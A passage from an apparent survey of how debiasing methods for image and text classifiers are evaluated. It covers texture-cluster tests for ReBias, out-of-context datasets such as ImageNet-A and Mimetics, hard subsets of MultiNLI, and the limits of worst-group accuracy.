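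Such instability is a useful warning, and checking for it takes no labels for b. One can repeat the search for exceptions from different random starting points and compare the lists of examples it returns. If the lists differ greatly, at least some of them must be wrong, though agreement doesn't prove them right.

Deng and colleagues tested two cues in photographs, using UrbanCars. Ordinary training and Just Train Twice both had a worst-group accuracy of 56.7%. When they added their penalty, which uses labels for both cues, to ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose to 82.7%. The penalty treats each cue separately and then averages, so it doesn't explicitly address combinations of the two.

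### Testing with texture clusters

With coloured digits, a researcher can generate test images in which the cue and the label are independent. Photographs with every combination of class and texture are much harder to get. Bahng and colleagues therefore constructed an approximate test from the ordinary validation images of their nine-class ImageNet:

1. They computed a Gram matrix for each image from an early layer of VGG16, a network pretrained on ImageNet.
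2. They grouped the matrices with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres, here nine, and assigns each image to the nearest one.
3. They calculated accuracy separately for each pair of texture cluster and class, such as crabs with a grass-like texture.
4. They averaged these accuracies, counting every pair equally but leaving out pairs with too few images (about ten or fewer).

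They repeated this with three clusterings and averaged the results. Counting the pairs equally gives more weight to unusual combinations, where a network that relies on texture should fail.

The last step can remove the cases that reveal the bias. Suppose a test set contains 100 cows and 100 camels, with 95% of each on the usual ground. A classifier that uses only the ground gets 100% on the two common pairs of animal and ground and 0% on the two rare ones, so its average over the four pairs should be 50%. But if the last step leaves out the rare pairs because they have only five images each, its "unbiased" accuracy rises to 100%.

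As the names "Face" and "Eye" suggest, the clusters are also not purely about texture. The "Face" cluster was dominant for dogs, cats and monkeys, and a dog may fall outside it only because its face is small or hidden. Low accuracy on such images could mean that they are hard to recognise, rather than that the network relies on texture.

The test is also circular, because both it and ReBias treat texture as local patterns of colour and edges. ReBias represents texture with a network that has a small receptive field, and the test defines texture by the responses of an early layer, which also has a small receptive field. If this definition misses a cue, such as a larger pattern in the background, training will probably leave the cue in place and the test will not reveal it.

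Applying the test to a model with a known bias is a simple check on the test itself. The BagNet in this experiment can use only small patches, so its accuracy should fall sharply when unusual textures count for more. It fell by 1.8 points, from 67.7% to 65.9%, while the ordinary network's fell by 2.0 points. On Biased MNIST, by contrast, the accuracy of the network restricted to colour fell from 100% to 10%. So the cluster test doesn't distinguish a network that is biased by design from an ordinary one, and a small improvement on it is weak evidence that a model relies less on texture.

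Another comparison by Bahng and colleagues has a similar problem. Four of the nine classes (dogs, cats, birds and monkeys) have a dominant texture cluster, and the ordinary network was more accurate on these (90.6%) than on the other five (86.3%). They interpret this gap as a sign of texture bias, but it was just as large with ReBias (94.8% and 90.4%). Either ReBias left this bias unchanged, or the four classes are easier to recognise.

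Later results also make the advantage of ReBias on photographs less certain. Nahon and colleagues list the same accuracy for ordinary training and ReBias, 94.0% on the nine-class ImageNet and 30.5% on ImageNet-A. The identical figures could be a copying error. But 30.5% for ordinary training is well above the 24.9% that Bahng and colleagues reported for it, and slightly above the 29.6% they reported for ReBias, so a better-trained ordinary network may do as well as one trained with ReBias.

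### Unusual contexts and other datasets

Testing on real out-of-context images avoids the need to define texture. This literature often uses ImageNet-A, which includes a photo of a bee at a hummingbird feeder that a network mistook for a hummingbird. But the photos in ImageNet-A were chosen because an ordinary ResNet-50 got them wrong, for whatever reason. Some are difficult without being out of context, so a network can score higher just by being better in general.

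Mimetics, the dataset of mimed actions, tests more directly whether a network recognises the movement. However, the mime artists may move differently from the people in the training videos, so the scene may not explain all of the drop in accuracy.

Different tests of this kind can disagree. Bahng and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary photographs. Adding restyled images to the training data raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 54.2% to 61.1%, while ReBias raised it to 57.5%. On ImageNet-A, the restyled images made almost no difference (24.6%, compared with 24.9% for ordinary training), so accuracy on corrupted images is not a good substitute for a test of bias.

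For language, researchers can write test sentences that break a known cue, as in HANS. They can also select hard examples from existing data, but the selection may then depend on a particular biased model. Xiong and colleagues used two hard subsets of MultiNLI, one of pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong and one of pairs that went against word patterns associated with a label. Dirichlet calibration raised the accuracy of inverse weighting from 78.4% to 78.9% on the first subset and from 77.1% to 80.8% on the second. Xiong and colleagues suspect the gain on the first subset was small because of how it was selected. A method could also do well on such a subset because its own bias-only model resembles the one used to select the examples.

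Testing a network on another dataset can reveal cues that nobody has thought of. Li and Vasconcelos did this by training on YouTube videos and testing on film clips. However, a new dataset changes more than the association between cue and label, so the cause of a gain or loss is hard to identify. The new dataset can also share the bias. For example, most photo collections show cows on grass, so a network that relies on grass would do well on them.

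### A small labelled set

When the cue has clear values, such as grass and sand, the most direct check is to label it in some validation examples, but finding enough of the rare examples is difficult. If a classifier gets 80% of 25 cows on sand right, the standard error is 8 points, so its true accuracy could easily be 65% or 95%. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points requires about 256 cows on sand. If only 5% of cows stand on sand, an annotator would have to look through about 5,100 photographs of cows to find that many.

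Using the bias predictor to find these examples saves work but distorts the test. The second predictor described above would find no cows on sand. One that recognises only bright sand would miss the cases where the main model might be most likely to fail.

A much smaller sample is enough to check the predictor for false alarms. About half of the photographs that the first predictor labelled "cow on sand" show grass, and a person would notice this after looking at 20 of them. Finding the exceptions that the predictor missed still requires looking at a random sample of the photographs it labelled "cow on grass".

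For textures, a labelled set has the same problem as a bias predictor, because annotators also need an agreed list of textures. They could still label a few specific combinations, such as animals with unusual fur, but this would test only the textures someone had thought of.

Deng and colleagues chose their models by worst-group accuracy on CelebA when gender was the only cue, but by average accuracy on UrbanCars and on a version of CelebA with two cues. They acknowledge that the choice of validation measure can distort comparisons of worst-group accuracy.

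### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Even a large, correctly labelled test set measures only one classifier's final predictions. Group DRO's score of 86.3% on CelebA did not reveal the gender cue that remained in its features. Deng and colleagues found the cue by training a new output layer on the biased data.

This doesn't prove that the original classifier was using gender, because a network can encode an attribute without its output layer relying on it, as Deng and colleagues point out. When they trained the new layer on group-balanced data instead, worst-group accuracy was roughly 79% to 84% for all the networks they tested, including the ordinarily trained one. So every network's features contained enough of the signal, and the result depended on how the last layer was trained.

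The test is important for anyone who plans to reuse a debiased network's features for another task. Someone who will use only the original classifier can worry less about what the features contain, as long as worst-group accuracy is high and the groups cover the right cues.

Measuring the features directly has a pitfall similar to that of the texture clusters. When Deng and colleagues added their penalty to Group DRO, some of the gender cue remained even though the penalised statistic, which is based on the distance between group averages, fell from 0.074 to less than 0.001. A separate classifier could still predict gender with 72.2% accuracy, while always answering "woman" would be right for about 58% of the training portraits. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the statistic only confirms that the penalty did what it was designed to do, because two groups can have the same average and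 still differ in other ways.
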